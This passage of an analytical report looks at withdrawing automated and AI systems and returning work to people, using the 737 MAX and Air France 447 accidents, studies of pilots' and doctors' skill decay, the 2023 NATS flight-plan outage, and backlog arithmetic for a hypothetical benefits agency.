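The aircraft was also gaining speed, because the engines were still near take-off power and the false sensor data kept the automatic throttle from receiving valid commands. Less than a minute after the crew used the cutout switches, the speed passed the 340-knot limit and set off another alarm. At higher speed the air presses harder on the tail, which makes the trim wheel harder to turn. The first officer tried the wheel for a few seconds and told the captain it wasn't working.

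The crew then switched the electric trim back on, probably because they had no other way to relieve the force on the columns. They trimmed the nose up twice, but only briefly. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into a field.

Investigators disagree about how much the pilots contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian bureau concluded that MCAS had put the aircraft into an "unrecoverable" dive and blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The US and French authorities objected. The NTSB (2022), which published its own comments because the Ethiopian report had left them out, accepted that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that a crew following existing procedures could have recovered.

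The flight data partly support that argument. The captain could have trimmed for longer before the crew used the cutout switches, and either pilot could have reduced the thrust. But the FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying depended on how many ordinary crews would do all this in time, and the argument doesn't help estimate that number. These two pilots remembered the central step and carried it out within 38 seconds, but they still lost the aircraft.

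### The grounding and the changes to the MAX

On March 12 the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the MAX, although authorities in China, Australia, Britain and several other countries had already done so. It grounded the plane the next day. By then, Boeing had shown it that the two crashed aircraft had followed similar flight paths, and investigators had found a part in the wreckage showing that the flaps were up, as they had to be for MCAS to activate.

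The worldwide MAX fleet was then 387 aircraft. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. During the grounding, airlines stopped carrying passengers on the MAX rather than having pilots fly it by hand.

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software in three ways. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high. It also cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't hold the nose up with the control column alone. Airlines also had to separate wiring that could have short-circuited and disabled the stabiliser's motor.

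The FAA also required every MAX pilot to train in a simulator. As late as January 2019, Boeing had proposed that pilots moving from the older 737 need only read about MCAS. The captain of flight 302 had prepared for the MAX with a computer-based course.

While the aircraft was out of service, Boeing also had time to find unrelated faults. In January 2020, the flight control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with the new software, a problem that had not appeared in simulators.

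### How Air France 447 stalled

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009, with 228 people on board, including three pilots who took turns resting. At about 2:00 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest, leaving the two co-pilots in the cockpit. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority, BEA, describes what happened next.

An aircraft's computers work out its speed from the air pressure in pitot probes, which are small tubes on the fuselage. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes shortly after 2:10. The displayed speed fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected.

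The flight control computers also changed from "normal law", which limits the pilot's commands so that the aircraft cannot stall, to "alternate law", which does not have that limit. The pilots therefore lost their stall protection at the moment they had to fly by hand.

The aircraft began to roll to the right. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and corrected the roll with large movements. He also pulled the nose up from about 2.5 degrees to 11, and the aircraft climbed and slowed. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose partway. One of the speed displays was correct again after 29 seconds. By then the aircraft had slowed by about 50 knots but had not yet stalled.

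About 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot applied full thrust and pulled up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

When the captain came back, a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. At about this point the computers rejected the speed readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

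### Training, displays and surprise

BEA found that neither co-pilot of Air France Flight 447 had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. In thin air, an aircraft responds differently to the controls and cruises closer to its stalling speed. The pilots' records show that each had done one simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings in the previous six months, so AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* is not quite right in reporting that they had no training in this. However, the exercise hadn't prepared them to recognise the problem in cruise.

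The displays made the problem harder to recognise. They showed no clear message that the speed readings disagreed, so the pilots had to work it out from a list of failed systems. The flight director, a pair of guiding bars on the main display, disappeared and came back, and BEA thought its indications might have led the crew to believe they were doing the right thing. No visual display confirmed the stall warning. Two brief warnings at the start could have seemed false, which would have made the long one easier to dismiss.

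BEA also found that the pilots handled the surprise of the autopilot disconnecting poorly, and that their division of work broke down as a result. In the handover briefing they discussed turbulence and the outside temperature, and one of them warned the cabin crew of a bumpy stretch, but BEA mentions no plan for losing the autopilot or the speed readings.

A single accident cannot show how much startle, an unclear display and a lack of practice each contributed. They also made each other worse, since a startled pilot needs a clear display more, and a pilot who has practised the situation is less likely to be startled.

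As with the MAX, a regulator had known about the fault and left crews to deal with it. AVweb reported that the European Aviation Safety Agency had analysed earlier cases of iced probes and confirmed that the failure was severe, but had decided not to require new probes. Replacement of the probes had begun on May 30, two days before the crash.

### How often do pilots recover?

Investigators write their longest reports about flights that crashed, which makes pilots look less reliable than they are. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They used the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. A third pilot in the cockpit may have helped.

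In October 2008, the flight computers of a Qantas A330 pushed its nose down twice in cruise because of false angle-of-attack data. More than 100 people were hurt, but the pilots regained control and landed. They had about 37,000 feet in which to recover, whereas the Ethiopian crew were close to the ground. BEA studied other A330s and A340s that had lost reliable speed readings in cruise, and all of them landed.

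RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory from a group of aviation authorities and companies in the Americas, cites Airbus figures showing that newer generations of aircraft have lower fatal accident rates. These figures suggest that pilots and automation together have become safer, but they don't show how often pilots recover when the automation fails.

Calculating how often pilots recover from automation failures would require a count of all such failures, including those that ended well, and the FAA doesn't collect even simpler data. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*, a US government audit, reported that automation is used for 90% of flight time but found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand.

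False sensor readings are known to have triggered MCAS on three passenger flights, of which one landed and two crashed. If 99 crews in 100 could cope, as the FAA assumed, the chance of two or more failures in three attempts would be about 3 in 10,000. Other crews may have recovered without anyone recording it, and two of the three flights took place before the directive. Still, the FAA's assumption was almost certainly too optimistic for crews who had not trained for this fault.

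### Sudden handovers and planned withdrawals

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA left MCAS on and relied on pilots to stop it if it malfunctioned. The Ethiopian crash is therefore strong evidence against leaving a faulty system running and relying on people to catch its errors in time, but much weaker evidence against taking a system out of use in advance.

Planned manual flying is very different from what these crews faced. RASG-PA recommends that pilots who want to practise it first consider their own fatigue, the weather, the traffic and any faults in the aircraft. They should then agree when to switch the automation off and on again, and how to share the work if something goes wrong. If the crew of flight 447 had prepared this way, they would have known who was flying and what pitch and thrust to hold without speed readings. But pilots who seldom fly by hand may still fly badly after a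 good briefing.

The housing benefit agency would plan its withdrawal, so it could choose the day and brief its caseworkers. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a claim can wait overnight. The caseworkers would have to cope with a growing queue, but probably not with the kind of shock that confused the Air France pilots.

Other lessons from the two accidents do apply to the agency. If it leaves the AI system on and has two caseworkers reread refusals, it is relying on them as the FAA relied on pilots, so it should measure how well they do. It could mix refusals it knows are wrong into the day's pile and count how many the caseworkers catch. The test should use the staff who will do the job, working at their normal pace, because Boeing's test pilot was very different from the first officer of flight 302.

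The agency should also find out what else will stop working if it switches the system off. The MAX's cutout switches disabled the electric trim along with MCAS. If the AI system also retrieves applicants' payslips, caseworkers may lose access to them on the day they have to decide every claim themselves.

Switching a system off doesn't undo what it has already done, either. The MAX's stabiliser stayed nose-down after the crew stopped MCAS, and the 600 households the agency wrongly refused would stay refused until somebody reopened their claims. The same twelve caseworkers would have to do that work.

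Some AI systems, such as an agent that adjusts a power grid or changes the settings of a computer network, leave people as little time to respond to a fault as an aircraft does. Their operators cannot count on a person to understand and correct a fault within seconds. They need a simple safe state that the equipment can reach without the agent, for example by holding its last approved settings, so that the people who take over have time to work out what went wrong.

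## How quickly do people lose the skills that manual operation needs?

Extra time to diagnose a failure helps only people who still know how to do the work, and automation takes away much of their practice. How fast they lose the ability depends on the skill. Airline pilots can still control an aircraft by hand after years of mostly automated flying, but many lose track of the route when a computer no longer tracks it for them. Within about three months of starting to use AI, doctors at four Polish clinics found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before. A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss after doctors stopped using AI.

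### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can make people less able to take over when it fails. She wrote mainly about industrial plants that run a continuous process. Designers automate these plants because they think operators are slow and make mistakes, but they leave operators the tasks they can't automate. Operators usually end up watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

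Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. The ability to judge the size and timing of adjustments fades without practice, so an operator who has spent a long time only watching may control the process like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy adjustment.

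Operators also need to know how the plant behaves to find the fault and choose a response. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how the plant behaves only by acting and seeing the results, and classroom teaching doesn't replace that experience.

Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when lack of practice has left them with less. Watching the automated system doesn't keep them in practice. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending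 on training, because their operators get the least practice.

The paper contains few measurements and deals mostly with sudden takeovers. A planned withdrawal avoids part of the problem. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, and an agency that chooses its withdrawal date can give its staff much longer to prepare. People who then do the work every day regain their skills, so the housing benefit agency's staff should perform worst at the start, while the queue is growing by 760 claims a day.

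### What airline pilots forget

Some evidence on skill decay predates highly automated cockpits. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and picturing where the aircraft was.

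In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether the same thing happens to pilots who fly regularly but leave most of the work to computers. They tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. Each flew an arrival, an approach to landing and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. A second pilot carried out their orders but gave no advice.

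The researchers tested hand control by varying the level of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot flew the programmed route. At the next, the pilots flew by hand, following the flight director's guidance bars while the automatic throttle set the thrust. At the lowest, they flew by hand from the basic instruments, without the autopilot or flight director. The table shows how often the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

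| Task | Autopilot on | By hand, with guiding bars | By hand, without guiding bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival, altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach, speed | Not tested | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach, altitude | Not tested | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach, speed | Not tested | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach, altitude | Not tested | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

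The only statistically significant difference was for speed in the missed approach, a hectic part of the flight. (The paper's text swaps the two conditions for this result, so these figures follow its table.) The pilots also stayed on course almost throughout. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand control and instrument scanning were a little rusty but largely intact, although only two of the 16 pilots practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

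The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map. They used radio beacons instead, an older method that all had learned in training but none still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen flew to it without trouble, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment.

The pilots lost track of where they were in the procedure. Four never set the course for the final approach, although it was printed on their chart. Seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

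The researchers also gave each pilot three instrument faults, with the warnings for them secretly disabled. Nearly all the pilots noticed each time that something was wrong, but they had more trouble acting on it. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters were working. When the heading indicator was wrong, only nine worked out the cause.

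The third fault made every speed display wrong, much as ice caused Air France flight 447 to lose its speed readings. Fifteen pilots diagnosed the fault, but fifteen also came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of the group set it off at least four times. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, which the co-pilot of flight 447 did not do, but only five added thrust.

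The pilots could still handle the aircraft, but many could no longer reliably keep track of where they were and what came next, or judge which instrument to believe. These results correct the common claim that automation makes pilots forget how to fly. They also affect what airlines should practise, because 11 of the 16 pilots maintained their skills by switching off the autopilot with the guiding bars still on, which mainly exercises the handling skill that lasts.

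Skill loss also matters when AI systems take over judgement. A caseworker who hasn't decided a claim for two years will probably still know how to fill in the form, but may no longer notice when a payslip contradicts the payroll database.

Inattention may explain part of the pilots' difficulty. About every two minutes, the researchers asked them whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Following the computer's work closely may keep pilots in practice, or pilots who navigate poorly may find the work less interesting to follow. A study of 16 people can't separate these two explanations.

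The study had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand, and nobody had tested these 16 earlier in their careers. Any estimate of how much skill they had lost is therefore an inference from their performance on the day of the test.

An older test was less reassuring about hand flying. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced US airline pilots who flew on basic instruments alone. Meeting the FAA's standard took 4 points out of 5, and their average scores were all below that, ranging from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops an aircraft flies while it waits to land. Yet 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The low scores for holding patterns could partly reflect poor planning, but a take-off is mostly handling, so hand-flying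 skills may fade more than the simulator study suggests.

There is no reliable curve of skill decline for calculating how often people need to practise. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, proposes one that assumes skill declines exponentially, so that the level after t months is R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt). If a pilot loses 30% in four months, λ is about 0.09, and the pilot would fall below 80% of the original level after two and a half months. But Leonidov credits the 30% figure to Casner and colleagues, who report no such number and did not follow anyone over time.

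### Doctors who began using AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer bowel cancers later. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

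*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial that used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the software.

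The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations they performed without AI afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because these doctors still examined patients without AI on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused when it was off. If so, their habit of paying attention had weakened, and it might recover faster than forgotten knowledge.

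However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Doctors who hurry may miss more, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) points out the missing data and says the adjustment may have missed differences between patients. Zhou also notes that detection was low throughout compared with the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

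One of the study's figures strengthens the suspicion that something besides skill had changed. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they had managed before they had AI at all. Since AI raises detection in most trials, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors less time. Budzyń and colleagues think instead that AI may have been making up for part of a decline it had caused, and that earlier trials may have overstated its benefit for the same reason.

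The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, though the men's drop could be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as they would if those high rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial more closely resembles a withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis.

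| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it, but the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors had used AI for only months. They also did not measurably improve while using it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

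Pedersen and colleagues point out that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, which would help in a withdrawal. But neither team tested the same doctors both while they were using AI and after they had stopped.

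A third study followed 53 doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with detection rates of 25% or more kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also mistakenly says the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced.

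The overall detection rate may also be a poor measure of the skill that matters most. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found large adenomas and cancers more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths.

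Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on doctors and AI in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. Of the review's nine main studies, only the Polish one tested doctors' unaided skill after they had been using AI. That study tested how well doctors spot things on a screen, so it provides little evidence about work that depends on reasoning through a case, as deciding a benefit claim often does.

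Some research outside medicine measures what happens while people use AI, not whether they lose skills afterwards. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote without AI. This suggests that they put in less effort, but they may have been just as able to write an essay without help the next day.

### Staff who never learned the work, and staff who leave

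The doctors in Poland had learned to examine patients long before AI arrived, and Casner's pilots had all learned to navigate by radio beacon. People like these can refresh skills they once learned, but an employee who joins after a system has taken over the work may never have learned to do it manually.

Former manual operators ran the automated plants of Bainbridge's day, and she reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Casner and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. They found that hand skills lasted in pilots who had once learned them thoroughly, but this may not hold if airlines cut back on basic training.

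Learning with AI doesn't always prevent people from acquiring a skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after AI than before, although three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI performed better later. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but a plausible reason for the result is that the trainee still moves the camera and decides what to remove, while the software points out things the trainee might have missed. A new caseworker whose AI system decides the whole claim doesn't get that practice or feedback.

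An organisation can also lose a skill that no individual has forgotten, because the people who have it leave. Suppose 15% of an agency's caseworkers leave each year, and their replacements only ever work with the AI system. After five years, about 44% of the staff will ever have decided claims by hand, and after ten years about 20%. Job cuts speed this up, and refresher courses can't reverse it. The agency would have to train people from scratch or hire experienced people from outside, as Ford did when it hired veteran engineers. Managers therefore need to know how many of their current staff have done the job without the system, and how well those people would do it now.

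### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that is impossible, she recommended simulators. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No one can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses.

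Aviation regulators recommend both hand flying and simulators. In a 2013 safety alert, the FAA told airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and it encouraged them to let pilots practise hand flying when the workload was low. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) recommends that pilots fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and possibly whole flights. The captain should decide each time, based on factors such as the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience.

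The FAA also advises against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand flying at night, and against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them. That is sensible, but it leaves airlines without a figure for how much practice is enough.

All of this is advice, and the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not checked whether airlines had increased hand flying after the 2013 alert. Two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew. Only two of the nine analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

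Formal tests can miss the problem too. A pilot who examines other pilots for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake, so a pass may show little about their hand flying. The FAA has since added manual exercises to its training requirements, including arrivals and departures flown by hand, stall recovery and the loss of reliable speed readings. But Leonidov notes that the rules still don't require hand-flying practice more often than the annual proficiency check, whereas the skills of the pilots in the 1971 experiment had declined after four months.

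Neither FAA document measures how much practice improves performance. In the simulator study, seven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training, but they handled the three faults no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. The auditors summarise a 2013 NASA study that supports this. It compared scripted, predictable emergencies with less predictable ones and found that what pilots learn in airline training may not carry over well to real flights.

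A useful drill must therefore include some surprise. The benefit agency could switch the AI system off for a day without announcing the date, and add test claims in which a payslip contradicts the payroll record. It could then count how many claims each caseworker decides and how many decisions are wrong, which it could not learn from rereading the emergency plan in a meeting.

### What practice costs

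Practice on real work can put other people at risk. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator, encourages hand flying in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights. But EASA wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers on board, and contrasts this with more recent FAA guidance that suggests extensive hand flying. It also asks airlines to monitor whether hand-flown flights deviate more often or further from the usual flight path, and to adjust their policies if they do. The recommendations are not mandatory. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

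The simulator results show why EASA is cautious. During the arrival, the pilots in Casner's study missed one assigned altitude in 48 with the autopilot on and five in 48 when flying by hand. Few such errors would cause an accident, but an airline can have its pilots practice in a simulator, where errors harm nobody, and limit practice on real flights to quiet conditions.

In medicine, having doctors work without AI to maintain their skills can harm patients. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Suppose a clinic performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and does 100 of them without AI to keep its doctors in practice. In about eight of those 100 patients, the doctor would miss an adenoma that they would have found with AI. That may be too much harm to accept in preparing for a withdrawal that might never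 happen. But if AI doesn't help experienced doctors, as in Norway, their practice without it would do patients almost no harm.

When work can wait, people can practise without exposing anyone to their mistakes. On a practice day, a caseworker could decide a batch of claims alone while the AI system runs in shadow mode, processing the same claims without its decisions taking effect. A colleague would review every claim on which the caseworker and the system disagree before the decision letters go out. Applicants would wait a little longer, but the caseworker would get the feedback that Bainbridge thought essential. The agency would also get a current estimate of its human baseline, the rate of harm to expect from the people who would take over.

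This still takes staff time. The agency needs fifty people to decide all its claims by hand. If each of them practised for one day a month, that would take fifty working days a month, or about two and a half full-time jobs. The agency has only twelve caseworkers, so the other 38 people would have to come from elsewhere in the agency and keep up a skill they hardly ever use in their own jobs.

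## What does a return to human operation cost, and which new harms does it bring?

Even staff who have kept in practice usually work more slowly than the system they replace, so work piles up from the first day of a withdrawal. In Britain, six hours without one automated system disrupted air travel for most of a week. A withdrawal may also need staff the organisation no longer employs, and the changeover can go wrong. Users who lose a service may turn to something more dangerous. People also make mistakes once they have taken over, as Washington's train drivers did when they passed red signals.

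### Six hours without automatic flight plans

On August 28, 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, the software that processes flight plans for British air traffic control shut itself down. NATS, the company that runs the service, had to process the plans by hand, as it would if it had suddenly withdrawn the software.

The software works out which part of each flight's route crosses UK airspace and passes the details to controllers. That morning it received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included a point at Devil's Lake, North Dakota, which has the same code, DVL, as Deauville in France. The software took DVL as the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, which placed the flight's exit before its entry. The software then shut down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan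 and shut down too, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, reports that the software handled 700 to 800 flight plans in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak times. Staff at the seven available terminals could enter about 60 an hour.

Controllers still had four hours of processed plans, but these went out of date as aircraft changed speed, route or altitude. Staff therefore spent most of their time updating flights already in the air, and NATS had to limit new ones. It allowed 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at about 14:30, and NATS lifted the last limits at 18:03.

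The failure caused no reported safety incidents, but airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 passengers, and another 95,000 waited more than three hours. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. According to NATS, about 75% of the day's planned flights operated, yet the backlog of passengers lasted for the rest of the week because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places and replacement flights filled up quickly.

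NATS told the panel that it would need about 200 more staff, working shifts around the clock during the seven busiest months, to enter flight plans by hand at 80% of the software's capacity. It estimated that this would cost £10.75 million a year and said that so much manual entry would cause more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that the extra staff could not be justified on grounds of either safety or cost.

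The cost argument against keeping extra staff to enter flight plans by hand is weaker than it looks. They would pay for themselves if they prevented one such day of disruption every seven to nine years, and the software had been in use for less than five years when it failed. But they couldn't have prevented all the disruption, and NATS would have paid their wages while airlines and passengers bore most of the losses. The safety argument is stronger, because people who enter flight plans in bulk only when the software fails would get little practice at it.

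Rolling back to an earlier version of the software might have been a less drastic response. In June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version would have passed the problem flight plan to a person and carried on with the rest. The supplier had lost that check when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS hadn't known the check existed. After a rollback, staff might have had to enter one plan by hand instead of hundreds an hour. But the supplier had rewritten the software to accommodate a change in Scottish airspace, which the old version might not have handled.

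### Why the backlog outlasts the withdrawal

Suppose the housing benefit agency finds three more caseworkers, so that its staff can decide 300 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each day. The queue grows by 700 claims a day, and a ten-day withdrawal leaves a backlog of 7,000.

The restored system can handle 1,200 claims a day, but 1,000 new ones still arrive, which leaves room for 200 from the queue. Clearing the backlog takes 7,000 ÷ 200 = 35 days. The ten-day withdrawal therefore delays claims for 45 days. In general:

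- Backlog = (daily arrivals − daily manual capacity) × days of withdrawal
- Days to clear it = backlog ÷ (daily capacity after the system returns − daily arrivals)

| Scenario | Backlog when the system returns | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 7,000 | 35 |
| The withdrawal lasts 20 days | 14,000 | 70 |
| Staff can decide 600 claims a day | 4,000 | 20 |
| The restored system handles only 1,100 a day | 7,000 | 70 |
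| Staff keep deciding 300 a day after the system returns | 7,000 | 14 |

The automated system's spare capacity matters as much as the number of staff. If the restored system could handle only 1,000 claims a day, the backlog would never shrink unless people kept working on it. The agency's easiest improvement is probably to keep the caseworkers on the queue for another two weeks.

If the agency decides claims in order of arrival, each applicant would wait much less than the 45 days. The longest wait would be about seven days, for someone who applies on the third day. But doubling the length of the withdrawal would quadruple the total waiting time across all applicants, because the queue would be twice as large and take twice as long to clear.

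The example optimistically assumes that the withdrawal creates no extra work. During disruption, airlines change flight plans more often as they look for ways around it, and each change adds manual work. Benefit applicants who hear nothing may apply again. If repeat applications raised arrivals to 1,100 a day until the queue was gone, the backlog would reach 8,000 and take 80 days to clear.

The agency could also take urgent claims first, such as those from people about to lose their homes. NATS similarly exempted some flights from its limits.

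### Finding people who can do the work

Ford's experience with automated quality checks shows that a company may take years to rebuild its expertise. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company added about 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of whom had worked for Ford before and others for its suppliers. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.

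Not all of the 350 engineers Ford added were returning employees, though some coverage made the move look like a sudden retreat from AI. Rosenholtz wrote in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* that Ford had rehired them because AI couldn't do the quality checks well enough, but also quoted a Ford statement that it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent".

Ford also kept the AI, and its camera system for checking hoses and electrical connections runs in 33 plants. The engineers reprogram AI tools, train younger colleagues and hold weekly design reviews to find faults before production starts. This is closer to keeping a system running with better supervision than to withdrawing it.

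It is hard to tell how much the engineers helped. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, but it had also reorganised its engineering and quality departments in 2023. Recalls were still costly in 2026, though Ford says recall costs take time to fall after quality improves.

Ford added these people at an average of about ten a month. An organisation that withdraws a system after an incident may need extra staff within days. If the benefit agency had only its original twelve caseworkers, its queue would grow by 3,800 claims for every working week it spent recruiting.

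Hiring enough people may not solve the problem either. On the day of the failure, the specialist on call was at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS calculated that keeping specialist engineers on site at all hours would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. It doubted that the new staff would stay expert, because its existing specialists learn by working on projects and the new ones would mostly be waiting for faults.

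### Errors in the changeover

Changing a system under pressure can make an incident worse. On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened.

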